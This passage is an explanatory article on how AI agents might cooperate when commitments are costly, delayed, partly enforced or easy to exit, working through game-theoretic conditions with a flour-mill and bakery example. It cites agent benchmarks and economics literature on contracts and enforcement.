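# Testing Whether AI Agents Cooperate When Commitments Are Costly, Delayed or Only Partly Enforceable

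## What a commitment is, and the four ways it can fall short

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose actions and carry them out through other software, often on behalf of a person or a firm. Companies have begun to let such agents spend money. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reported in November 2026 that companies can give an agent a budget and rules and let it choose the software. Agents also negotiate supplier contracts, and according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), firms are still working out how much authority the agents should have. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to hire each other as well. For example, one robot could pay another to do a job nearby, and the second could pay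 a third party for information on whether the price is fair.

A commitment here means a stated undertaking about future action, whether or not anything enforces it. Suppose a flour mill's agent and a bakery's agent agree that the mill will deliver on the first of the month and the bakery will pay on the thirtieth. Until then, the mill has neither its flour nor its money, only the bakery's commitment to pay. The mill might be able to rely on that commitment because a court could order the bakery to pay, because the bakery might want flour again next month, or because the bakery might have left money with someone both sides trust. Any of these safeguards can be weak, expensive or slow, and agents may then behave quite differently from the way they behave under perfect enforcement or none.

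### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game is a situation where each party's result depends on the other parties' choices as well as its own. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. Suppose the mill can ship good flour or pass off a cheaper grade, and the bakery can pay in full or invent a complaint to pay less. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the mill's payoff and the second is the bakery's.

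| | Bakery cooperates | Bakery defects |
|---|---|---|
| Mill cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Mill defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these payoffs and describes cooperation as giving up 1 so that the other player receives 2. Defection is the dominant action, meaning that it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does. It yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

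A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Both firms would prefer the outcome that gives them 2 each, but either could then gain by defecting alone.

When players move in sequence, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Say the bakery owes \$1,000, and the mill threatens a lawsuit that would recover the \$1,000 but cost the mill \$1,500. If the bakery believes the threat and pays, the mill never has to sue and neither side has a reason to change its plan, so the plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if the bakery refused, the mill would lose \$500 by suing, so it would drop the matter. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such plans by requiring each player's strategy to be a best reply from every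 point the game could reach, including points that play never arrives at. Much of the theory of enforcement depends on this requirement, because a penalty that costs more to impose than it brings in is a weak deterrent.

Refusal to cooperate can come from distrust rather than temptation. Tewolde and colleagues also use a trust game in which an investor decides whether to hand over more money, and a partner, without seeing that decision, decides whether to share the returns. If the partner shares, the investor gets 10 by investing and 6 by holding back. If the partner keeps everything, the investor gets 0 by investing and 4 by holding back. Defecting is a dominant strategy only for the partner. The investor holds back out of distrust, and a mill that declines to deliver first may be in the same position.

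### Promises, contracts, penalties, deposits and mediators

A bare promise is cheap talk, a message that binds no one and doesn't change the payoffs. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests promises of this kind. Every player has a publicly announced action, then picks an action in private, with no penalty for switching. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection stays dominant because such talk leaves the payoffs unchanged. A binding pledge by only one side does not help either. If the mill irrevocably binds itself to ship good flour, the bakery still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. A useful commitment has to depend on what the other party does or change the payoff from defecting.

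*Empty Commitments* (2026) takes from the philosophy of language the idea that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot perform it, and applies it to agents whose abilities depend on how someone has set them up. For example, an agent with no memory between sessions might promise another firm that it will check an invoice on the thirtieth. When it doesn't, the firm suffers the same harm as from a deliberate breach, but an observer cannot learn from the failure whether the agent was willing to keep its word.

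A contract is an agreement in a form that both sides have accepted and that an outsider can consult. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) stress that an authority cannot enforce an agreement without knowing what the parties agreed. Researchers use the word for agreements that differ greatly in how strongly they bind the parties. Tewolde and colleagues treat a contract as a set of automatic payments between players that depend on their actions. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) treat a contract as a description of what counts as compliance, and a party can still choose not to comply. Their contracts can also be incomplete in two ways. The terms may leave several courses of action open, as when a flour contract specifies the weight but not the protein content, or events may make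 the terms impossible to meet.

A penalty, written F, is what a party loses when it breaks a commitment and somebody enforces it. A certain and immediate penalty of 2 for defecting would cut the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 1 and make cooperation the dominant action. However, somebody has to collect the penalty after the breach. A deposit avoids this problem because the bakery hands over the money before the flour leaves the mill and loses it if it fails to pay. But even an honest bakery then has money tied up for a month, and the mill is protected only up to the amount of the deposit. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adds that the protection from a deposit or insurance also depends on which events it covers, what evidence establishes a claim, and whether the promised compensation is available.

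In game theory, a mediator is a third party that players can let act for them, following a plan everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate on behalf of both firms if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a firm that delegates alone. A firm that delegates therefore doesn't risk being the lone cooperator, who gets 0. This arrangement involves no fines, but it requires players to give up the decision itself, which is a lot to ask of a firm that has only just handed its decisions to an agent.

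### Four departures from a free and binding commitment

An ideal commitment would require no sacrifice to make. Any breach would be detected immediately and would always bring a sufficient penalty, which neither party could avoid by leaving first. Real commitments fall short of this ideal in four ways.

Enforcement may be uncertain or partial. It is uncertain when a breach might go unpunished, as when a passenger without a train ticket pays the penalty fare only if an inspector boards. The enforcement probability, q, is the chance that somebody detects a breach and collects the penalty. Enforcement is partial when the penalty is collected but is too small, or when it applies only to the terms that an outsider can check. A penalty of 4 collected half the time and a penalty of 2 collected every time both average 2 per breach, but the first leaves half of all breaches unpunished, and an agent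 that learns from experience may notice. Relying on reputation instead of courts does not remove the problem. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that legal contracts are incomplete and costly to enforce, while reputation needs accurate monitoring and patient players.

Commitments also carry fees. House buyers pay an escrow agent to hold the purchase money until the deeds change hands, and they pay even if the seller turns out to be honest. A party owes the commitment fee, c, even if everyone complies, whereas a penalty falls only on a party in breach and a deposit is returned to a party that complies. A penalty gives a party that has signed a reason to perform, but the fee has already been spent by then, so its direct effect is on whether the party signs.

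A commitment can also fall short because of delay. Wyse and colleagues give the example of a person who pays a contractor for a house that will not be ready for more than a year. A badly laid roof may not leak until the second winter, and the time before the breach becomes visible is the observation lag, L. A lawsuit over the roof may take another two years, and the whole time from breach to penalty is the delay, d. While the house is being built, the client has already sunk money into it and is open to hold-up, in which the contractor can press for a higher price, knowing that a replacement would cost even more.

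Finally, a party may leave. A tenant who moves abroad owing a month's rent leaves the landlord with few ways to collect it. Leaving need not be a breach, since many contracts allow it with notice, but the possibility weakens any agreement that relies on future dealings. The size of this effect depends on the outside option, v, which is what the party gets per round after leaving. Leaving may be very easy for software. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and terminate AI agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity relies on.

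The four shortfalls interact. For example, a delayed penalty that a customer owes after sixty days is close to no penalty if the customer can close its account after thirty.

### Entering, keeping and gaining

A test of commitments can measure three outcomes, and results can be good on one but bad on another. Take-up is the share of cases in which parties enter an available commitment. Compliance is the share of obligations that parties fulfill once they have committed. Welfare is how much better off the parties end up.

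In a hypothetical experiment, 100 pairs of firms face the prisoner's dilemma above, and each pair can sign a contract. Forty pairs sign, so take-up is 40 percent. Both firms cooperate in 36 of these pairs, and one firm defects in each of the other 4. In the 60 pairs without a contract, both firms defect. Compliance is 95 percent, because the signing firms meet 76 of their 80 obligations. The average payoff, leaving penalties aside, is 1.38, compared with 1 if there were no contracts and 2 if every firm cooperated. If each signing firm pays a fee of 0.5, the average drops to 1.18. An experimenter who reported only compliance would make this contract sound like a near-complete success.

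The firms that signed may also be the ones that would have cooperated anyway, in which case even less of the cooperation is due to the contract. An average may not show who gained. If only one party breaches, the two receive 3 in total, more than the 2 they receive under mutual defection, but the party in breach gets all 3. Wyse and colleagues therefore record the players' joint reward and whether both players did better than they could have done with no dealings.

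Sajja and Zimmermann measure compliance both as the share of turns in which an agent complies and as the share of games that contain any violation. An agent that performs ten obligations and skips the last payment does well on the first measure but badly on the second. They also distinguish unilateral breach, where the other side has complied so far, from breach in response to a breach. For example, a bakery that withholds payment for flour it has already baked breaches unilaterally, while one that withholds payment because the flour never came is responding to the supplier's breach.

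### Serving a principal and keeping a promise

The mill's agent acts for a principal, the person or firm that gave it the task, and deals with a counterparty whose interests may conflict with the principal's. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, argue that developers have mostly built and tested agents for settings with no counterparty, where an agent should help whoever is talking to it. In their example of a used-car sale, the owner asks \$15,000, would accept \$12,000, and tells the agent to keep that minimum secret. A buyer then asks for the lowest acceptable price. If the agent helpfully reveals it, the owner could lose up to \$3,000.

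The law has long required the same partiality of human agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes the duty of loyalty in American agency law, under which everything the agent does within the relationship must be for the principal's benefit. An agent sent to buy 100 widgets for \$10,000 who finds them for \$9,000 may not keep the difference. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five duties of this kind into events that a program can check. Four of them (loyalty, obedience to the authority granted, confidentiality and diligence) protect the principal. The fifth, candor, includes making no false factual claims on the principal's behalf. None of the five requires the agent to keep its promises to a counterparty.

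So an agent can be disloyal to the counterparty while obeying its principal's instruction. If the bakery tells its agent to maximize profit, and nothing will happen to the bakery if it does not pay for the flour, the agent follows that instruction by withholding the money. Sajja and Zimmermann warn that principals may encourage breach for the extra profit. In their main tests, both they and Tewolde and colleagues tell agents to maximize their own payoff. A high rate of breach under that instruction shows what agents do when told to look after one side, but it is weaker evidence about an agent whose principal has also told it to honor agreements.

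There is a good argument that a loyal agent should keep its promises. Counterparties will not deal with an agent they expect to cheat, so a principal benefits from having an agent that reliably complies, even if breaking a promise would gain the principal more when it comes due. This holds only if counterparties can tell reliable agents from unreliable ones beforehand. Otherwise, the reliable agent forgoes the gains from cheating and gets no extra business in return.

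A principal also cannot cancel a debt by giving an order. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) holds that standing, not rank, should decide who can release an agent from a promise. The mill can waive the bakery's payment because the promise was made to the mill, but the bakery's manager cannot, however senior. Breaches are also hard to penalize because, as Riedl and Desai observe, software agents cannot face fines or prison as human agents can. A penalty has to fall on the principal, and it influences the agent's choice only to the extent that the agent takes the principal's losses into account.

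### Where existing tests sit

Most tests of language model agents avoid these complications. They use either contracts that are free and always take effect, like those of Tewolde and colleagues, or promises that have no force, like the announcements of Shi and colleagues. Sajja and Zimmermann found that earlier work on negotiation between such agents covered only one-off exchanges and self-executing contracts. The mill's situation lies between these extremes. It can sue, for a fee, and may collect some of the money next year if the bakery is still in business.

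## What theory predicts about fees, weak enforcement, delay and exit

Simple algebra shows how weak, late or expensive enforcement can become before a commitment stops working. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting gains a firm 1, whatever the other firm does, so a commitment works if breaking it costs at least that much. Until the discussion of risk below, we assume each firm cares only about its own average payoff.

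### A single encounter

Suppose both firms have signed a contract to cooperate, and a firm in breach loses F with probability q. If the other firm cooperates, complying yields 2 and defecting yields 3 − qF. If the other firm defects, complying yields 0 and defecting yields 1 − qF. In both cases, complying is at least as good as defecting when

qF ≥ 1.

A penalty of 2 is therefore enough if somebody collects it at least half the time. At q = 0.4 the expected penalty is only 0.8, and defection is again the dominant action. Taken literally, the condition predicts that every firm defects at q = 0.49 and cooperates at q = 0.51. If compliance instead rises gradually with q in an experiment, the agents are probably making errors or differ in how they weigh the penalty.

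The threshold is the same whether the penalty goes to the victim or to a third party, because a firm's own choice doesn't affect what it receives for the other firm's breach. But compensation can matter to a firm deciding whether to sign. If the victim receives a penalty of 2 half the time, it averages 1 instead of 0.

A firm that signs and expects both sides to comply gets 2 − c, where c is the fee. If both would defect without the contract, signing is worthwhile when c ≤ 1. If they would have cooperated anyway, perhaps because they trade every month, the contract adds nothing and any fee is wasted. If each firm pays the fee when it signs, but the contract takes effect only if both sign, a firm that expects the other to refuse would lose c by signing alone. Both may therefore turn down a contract that would benefit them both. Charging the fee only after both have signed removes this risk.

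If a firm that complies is still penalized F by mistake with probability w, complying yields an expected 2 − wF, so deterrence requires (q − w)F ≥ 1. When the penalty goes to a third party, the highest fee worth paying falls to 1 − wF. With F = 2, q = 0.6 and w = 0.1, the penalty is just large enough to deter breach, and the contract is worth a fee of up to 0.8. A less accurate inspector might catch only 20 percent of breaches and still accuse 10 percent of honest firms. Deterrence would then require a penalty of at least 10, and an honest firm would expect to lose at least 1, which is everything it gains from the contract.

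A firm can also lose only a limited amount, K, perhaps because it has posted a deposit of that size or keeps no more than that in its account. The expected loss from breach is then q times the smaller of F and K. If K is 0.8, the firm loses at most 0.8 even when enforcement is certain, so no value of q is high enough to deter breach. If K is 1.5, q has to be at least two-thirds, however large the contractual penalty. This is a problem with agents that trade through small accounts, unless their principals are liable for the rest.

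### Late penalties

People and firms usually care less about a loss next year than about the same loss today. The discount factor, β, is the value today of one unit a period from now. If a firm gains from a breach immediately but pays the penalty d periods later, compliance requires

qβ^d F ≥ 1.

With F = 2, q = 0.6 and β = 0.9, an immediate penalty has an expected cost of 1.2. A one-period delay reduces this to 1.08, which still deters breach, but a two-period delay reduces it to 0.97, which does not. Raising the penalty to 2.06 would restore deterrence with a two-period delay. A ten-period delay would require a penalty of about 4.8, which may be more than the firm can lose.

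The party in breach may also disappear while the other side waits. If it has a 10 percent chance each period of closing its account or running out of money, the expected cost of breach shrinks by another tenth per period. In the same example, even a one-period delay is then too long.

Delay also affects the decision to sign. If a firm pays the fee now but the exchange happens five periods later, the gain of 1 is worth 0.59 today, so the firm should refuse any fee above 0.59.

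### Deterrence and attitudes to risk

The comparison between the gain from a breach and its expected cost is familiar from the economics of crime. Becker (1974) assumes in *Crime and Punishment* that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the time and resources on something else. On this assumption, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits and need not have unusual motives.

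For someone who cares only about the average payoff, a fine of 10 collected a tenth of the time deters as well as a fine of 2 collected half the time. Becker points out that the first is much cheaper for society, because catching offenders takes police and courts, while a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. If offenders are neutral or averse to risk, the cheapest policy in Becker's model is to catch almost nobody and impose enormous fines on those who are caught. This fails in practice partly because there is a limit to what an offender can lose. A firm that can lose at most 3 faces an expected penalty of only 0.3 from a fine of 10 collected a tenth of the time.

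The other difficulty is that people don't all treat risk alike. A firm that defects against a cooperator gets 3 if it escapes enforcement and 3 − F if it doesn't, while a firm that complies gets 2 for certain. Suppose a risk-averse firm values a payoff of x at √x, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before, and a risk-seeking firm values it at x². The table shows how likely enforcement must be before each prefers to comply.

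| Attitude to risk | q needed when F = 2 | q needed when F = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Averse (√x) | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Neutral (x) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Seeking (x²) | 0.63 | 0.56 |

A larger penalty strongly deters a risk-averse firm but has little effect on a risk-seeking one, which is deterred only if it thinks it will probably be caught. So two agents can respond differently to the same contract without either making an error.

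Becker cites studies of seven major felonies in which offenses usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment, and infers that offenders on balance like risk. *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* argues that this inference fails when offenders can lose what they took or when attempts can fail. If offenders have to return what they took when caught, a higher chance of being caught also reduces their expected gain, so even someone who dislikes risk may respond strongly to that chance. Likewise, an AI agent that responds more to the chance of enforcement than to the size of the penalty doesn't necessarily like risk.

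### Agreements that enforce themselves

Many agreements survive without a penalty because both sides want to keep trading. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, describes a relationship in which no outsider intervenes and each party decides whether to continue. A party stops if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing.

Suppose the mill and the bakery play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with probability δ of another round after each one. The uncertain ending matters because if both knew which round was the last, both would defect in it. Defecting in the round before would then have no later consequences, so they would defect in that one too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round.

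Suppose each firm cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. The expected number of rounds, including the current one, is 1/(1 − δ), which is 5 when δ is 0.8. Two firms that cooperate throughout expect 10 each. A firm that defects now gets 3, followed by an expected four rounds at 1, for a total of 7. In general, cooperation requires

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

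If the firms also discount the future, βδ replaces δ. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, make the equivalent point that a chance of the relationship ending works like a higher interest rate. An agent that expects to be replaced next week has little reason to protect a relationship, unless it cares about its principal's future business.

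Permanent retaliation is harsher than it needs to be, and it may not be believable. After a breach, each firm would get 1 per round instead of the 2 it could get by cooperating, so both would want to resume cooperation. If they expect to do so immediately, a breach carries no penalty. They can instead retaliate for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate again. A defector gains 1 at once and loses 1 in each round of retaliation, so the punishment is long enough when δ + δ² + … , with one term per round, is at least 1. Two rounds are enough at δ = 0.8, and three at δ = 0.6.

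#### When a breach takes time to notice

With no observation lag, a defector gets one round at 3 before the other firm retaliates. With a lag of L rounds, it gets L + 1 such rounds. Returning to permanent retaliation, the defector gains 1 in each of those rounds and loses 1 in each round after them. Adding up both streams gives the condition

δ^(L+1) ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.8, the left side is 0.64 with a lag of one round, 0.51 with two and 0.41 with three, so cooperation can survive a lag of two rounds but not three. If the firms also discount the future at β = 0.9, cooperation can survive a lag of only one round.

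#### When a defector can leave

So far, the defector has had to stay and accept 1 per round. Suppose it can leave instead and get v per round elsewhere, for the same expected number of rounds. It leaves if v is greater than 1, and cooperation requires

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δv/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/(3 − v).

At δ = 0.8, cooperation fails once v exceeds 1.75. If v is still below 2, the firms earn more by cooperating, at 2 per round, than by leaving immediately, but each can earn even more by defecting once and then leaving.

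Slow discovery of defection harms cooperation more when exit is easy, and vice versa. With both, the condition for cooperation becomes δ^(L+1) ≥ 1/(3 − v). The table gives the highest outside option at which cooperation can survive.

| Observation lag | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rounds | 1.33 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| 1 round | fails | 1.44 | 1.77 |
| 2 rounds | fails | 1.05 | 1.63 |
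| 3 rounds | fails | fails | 1.48 |

At δ = 0.8, cooperation can survive a lag of two rounds if the defector has no outside option better than mutual defection. With that lag, an outside option only slightly better than mutual defection is enough to end cooperation.

The value of an outside option can depend on how everyone else trades. Kranton's *Reciprocal Exchange* (1996) models self-enforcing exchange alongside an ordinary market where people trade for money. If more people trade in the market, someone who has cheated a partner may find a new one there more easily. A marketplace that helps agents find strangers to trade with could therefore weaken long-term relationships among its users.

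Parties may also misrepresent their alternatives. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies a principal whose outside option is hidden from the other side. In the model, a principal with the bargaining power has a reason to understate that option, so that its promises of future payment look credible, and then to break them. When the other side has the bargaining power, the principal prefers to overstate it to get a better deal.

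#### Sharing the gains

The two firms need not have equally good alternatives. *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 1989) studies a firm and a worker whose performance a court cannot verify. It shows that an agreement can enforce itself if the parties' combined gain from continuing it, rather than ending it, is large enough. They can divide this gain in different ways, because payments between them can give each side a reason to stay.

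For example, suppose the mill could get 1.9 per round elsewhere and the bakery only 1. At δ = 0.8 the mill would defect and leave. But the bakery can offer to pay the mill at the end of every round in which both cooperated. Any payment from 0.12 to 0.6 is enough to make the mill stay without making the bakery want to cheat.

MacLeod and Malcomson also find that deposits and severance pay do not widen the range of agreements a firm and a worker can sustain. In their model, the court can see payments and whether the worker is employed, but it can't tell who ended the relationship. A firm that wants to fire someone can make the job unbearable until they quit, and a worker who wants to leave can behave badly enough to get fired. A deposit between two agents has the same weakness if whoever holds it can't establish who was at fault.

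### When formal enforcement helps or harms trust

A partly enforceable contract often adds to the incentives that a relationship already provides. Suppose the expected penalty is 0.5, which is too low to prevent a breach in a single encounter, and the firms stop signing contracts if a breach occurs. The immediate gain from defecting falls from 1 to 0.5, so cooperation requires δ ≥ 1/3 instead of 1/2. At δ = 0.4, the penalty and the relationship together are enough to sustain cooperation, though neither would be enough alone.

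Formal enforcement can also improve what a party gets after betraying the other. Suppose the mill and the bakery could always trade a standard grade of flour under a fully enforceable contract, earning 1.8 each per round. They would prefer to trade the better flour informally and earn 2 each, but at δ = 0.8 informal trade fails once this fallback exceeds 1.75. Since the formal contract gives them 1.8, they earn only that, when they could have earned 2 each without it.

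Baker and colleagues analyze this problem for employers who promise bonuses. A court can enforce a bonus based on something countable, such as units produced, but rewarding only what is countable distorts the work. At Sears, commissions on the profits from car repairs led mechanics to persuade customers to buy repairs they didn't need. A manager can judge the worker's whole contribution, but no court can check that judgment, so the firm may refuse to pay a bonus the worker has earned. The firm keeps its promise only if losing the worker's trust would reduce its future profits by a present value at least as large as the bonus.

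Baker and colleagues' formulas imply that, at an interest rate of 8 percent and with the effort costs and outside wage in their illustration, a firm with no formal measure of performance could credibly promise a bonus worth 69 percent of the worker's contribution. That bonus would achieve about 91 percent of the maximum possible value of output minus the cost of effort. But if a formal contract could achieve 52 percent of that value by itself, a firm that broke its promise would have such a good fallback that no informal bonus would be credible, and the firm and the worker would be left with the 52 percent.

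The effect reverses when the formal contract is too poor to be profitable alone. In that case, a firm that breaks its promise has to shut down. Better measurement makes the relationship more valuable without improving this fallback, so the firm can credibly promise a larger informal bonus. The welding equipment maker Lincoln Electric paid workers a formal piece rate and an informal bonus based on managers' judgments of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. In a typical year, the bonus made up half of their income.

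*Relational Contracting, Negotiation* belongs to a line of research, including Levin (2003), in which one agreement can have a part that outsiders enforce and a part that the parties enforce themselves. It also finds that the two parts can strengthen each other. In one of its examples, an organization has strict attendance rules that managers routinely let employees bend. The strict rules plausibly support this informal understanding because returning to them would hurt, which gives both sides something to lose if the understanding breaks down.

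The effect of adding formal enforcement depends on whether it mainly reduces the gain from a breach or mainly improves agents' payoffs after one. In an experiment where agents lose access to the contract once they cheat, only the first effect can occur.

### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

A penalty applies only to a breach, and some of the worst behavior in a relationship breaks no term of the contract. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for its coal. The plant needs pure coal, but the contract does not cover every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. The mine can therefore demand a high price for switching to cleaner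 coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive for the plant.

This is hold-up, and most of the harm can come from investments that firms avoid because they expect it. Suppose the bakery is considering a \$100,000 oven that works only with this mill's flour and would raise the two firms' joint profits by \$160,000. Once the bakery has bought the oven, the mill can threaten to stop supplying it and bargain for half of the extra profit. The bakery would be left with \$80,000, which is less than the oven cost. If it foresees this, it won't buy the oven, and the two firms will lose a net gain of \$60,000 without any breach or dispute that an observer could see.

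Hart and Sanford Grossman, and later Hart and John Moore, concluded that the outcome in such cases depends on who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out, a right they identify with ownership. If the power plant buys the mine, it can order cleaner coal and replace a manager who refuses, so it can safely build next door. But a mine manager who once profited from new ideas now needs the plant owner's permission to use them, and so has less reason to come up with any. Buying the mine also achieves little if nobody else can run it, because the manager, now an employee, can still use the plant's dependence to demand better terms.

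Hold-up is less of a problem when the contract can cover the investment. The mine could pay the plant in advance for locating next door, to make up for the bargaining power the mine will have later. Investments that a contract can't easily describe, such as how well the plant adapts its boiler to the mine's coal, are harder to protect this way.

According to VoxEU, Hart largely moved away from the theory because of an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Roughly, they argued that parties who can foresee how much they stand to gain or lose could agree in advance on a procedure that makes honest reporting worthwhile for both, even if they can't describe the events that would cause those gains or losses. The contract would then have far fewer gaps than the theory assumes. This leaves open whether firms or software agents could run such a procedure in practice.

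### Paying to withdraw

Preventing breach is reasonable in the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defection reduces the firms' total payoff from 4 to 3. But in real trade, circumstances change, and sometimes everyone could be better off if a party did not perform.

Suppose the mill has agreed to sell flour to the bakery for \$1,000, payable on delivery. The flour is worth \$1,200 to the bakery. A hotel then offers the mill \$1,500. If the mill sells to the hotel and pays the bakery \$200 for its lost profit, the mill keeps \$1,300 and the bakery is no worse off than if it had received the flour. This is efficient breach. Expectation damages require a party in breach to pay what the other side would have gained from performance, which leads the mill to break the contract only when someone else values the flour more than the bakery does.

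That reasoning depends on the mill paying damages. If the bakery collects only half the time, the mill's expected cost of breaking the contract is \$100, and it will sell to anyone who offers more than \$1,100. A buyer who values the flour at \$1,150 would then get it, even though the bakery values it more. Damages of \$400 would restore the right incentive if the mill could pay them.

Critics of efficient breach doubt that the victim ends up as well off as if the promise had been kept. A bakery that runs out of flour may lose customers, and it would struggle to prove how many. It may also spend most of its \$200 collecting the money. The mill could instead have asked to be released, and the two could have shared the extra \$300. Defenders answer that such bargaining takes time and that the bakery might hold out for nearly all of the gain. Critics also object on moral grounds that a promise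 to deliver flour is not a promise either to deliver it or to pay compensation. This objection is much weaker if both sides agreed from the start that the mill could do either.

Contracts can also be flexible from the start. The economist Eric Rasmusen argues that requirements contracts, which let the buyer choose how much to take at agreed prices, have an advantage when dealing with a breach costs too much for efficient breach to work.

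Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, designed flexible contracts for software agents. Either side may withdraw at any time by paying the other an amount fixed in the contract. A very high amount makes the contract binding in practice, while an amount of zero leaves both sides free to withdraw. Nobody needs to verify why an agent is leaving. By contrast, a contract that tries to list every event that should change the parties' obligations can grow impossibly long, and an agent that alone observes an event may lie about it.

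In their main example, a buyer needs a task done and a seller could do it, but each expects a later offer from someone else. The price in the buyer's later offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the price in the seller's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 110. If they wait, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the seller expects to earn 55. No binding contract can satisfy both, since the buyer won't agree to more than 50 and the seller won't accept less than 55.

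Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, and that the buyer must pay 30 to withdraw and the seller 20. The seller decides first whether to withdraw. The buyer will withdraw if it finds a price below 22.5, which happens 22.5 percent of the time. The buyer's expected cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and the seller's expected income rises from 55 to about 61.7. Both gain because each can withdraw to take an unusually good offer.

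The right to withdraw also gives each agent a reason to wait for the other to withdraw first. A seller that ignored this possibility would leave for any offer above 72.5, which is the contract price plus the 20 it must pay to withdraw. But the buyer might withdraw first, in which case the seller would collect 30 instead of paying 20, so the seller stays unless it has an offer above about 87. As a result, both agents can stay in a contract that each would gain by leaving. Sandholm and Lesser prove that such contracts can still make deals possible that binding contracts cannot.

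If the buyer's payment for withdrawing is so high that the buyer never withdraws, the deal in this example benefits both sides only when the seller's payment is between 2.5 and about 34. A smaller payment gives the buyer too little security, and a larger one gives the seller too little freedom to withdraw. The original model takes the payments as given once the contract starts, but Bo An and Victor Lesser (2011) later let agents negotiate them together with the price. The benefits depend on agents paying when they withdraw. If they can often avoid paying, the contract gives less security than its terms suggest.

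These contracts make compliance harder to measure. An agent that withdraws and pays has done what the contract allows, while one that withdraws without paying has broken it. A test that counts both as defection would penalize the first agent for using the contract as its designers intended.

### Why cooperation can fail even when the conditions hold

When the conditions for repeated games hold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If the bakery will defect in every round whatever happens, the mill's best reply is to do the same, however high δ is. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support a subgame perfect equilibrium with outcomes that are better for everyone, but players still have to reach it.

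Whether the mill and the bakery cooperate depends largely on what each expects the other to do. Suppose the mill thinks the bakery will either always defect or cooperate until the mill defects, and the mill is choosing between the same two strategies. At δ = 0.8, starting with cooperation is worthwhile if the mill gives the bakery at least a 25 percent chance of cooperating too. At δ = 0.6, where cooperation is still possible in theory, the chance must be at least two-thirds. Two agents who understand the game perfectly could therefore still fail to cooperate under these conditions.

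MacLeod and Malcomson find the same problem in a whole labor market. Unemployed workers and unfilled jobs can coexist even though a worker and a firm could make a self-enforcing agreement that would benefit both. They don't make it because neither believes the other would keep it. If people are willing to renegotiate after a breakdown, either all the workers find jobs or all the jobs get filled, but the theory still doesn't determine who gets the gains. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues note that games like their supplier contracts also have equilibria with no trade, and others in which negotiation is meaningless talk.

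The probability of enforcement depends on the enforcer's incentives, even when a formula treats it as fixed. Somebody has to inspect, judge and collect, and must have a reason to do so. Watson, in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, remarks that "at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement." For instance, a marketplace might reliably seize the deposits of small traders who cheat but hesitate when its largest customer does.

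## Population models of costly commitments

Whether an agent should make a commitment can depend on how many of the agents it meets will keep theirs. Evolutionary game theory studies this by following a whole population, instead of one pair, to see which strategies survive. Each player has a fixed strategy rather than working out an equilibrium, meets others at random, and occasionally copies someone who is earning more. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the approach in work on animal conflict.

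In the simplest version, the replicator equation, a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist any rival that appears in small numbers. Most of the models below add chance and use about 100 players. A player compares its payoff with that of another player and copies the other's strategy with probability

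1/(1 + e^(−sΔ)),

where Δ is how much more the other player earns and s is the strength of selection. At s = 0.1, a common choice in this work, a player copies someone who earns 1 more 52.5 percent of the time. Players also occasionally switch to a random strategy, so no strategy disappears for good. The main result is usually the share of time that each strategy prevails in the long run.

### Proposing, accepting and faking

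*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) adds a costly commitment to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A proposer offers a commitment to cooperate and pays a fee, c, to set it up. If the other player refuses, the two don't play and both get 0. If the other player accepts and then defects, it pays the proposer compensation, F. When two proposers meet, only one pays the fee, so each pays c/2 on average.

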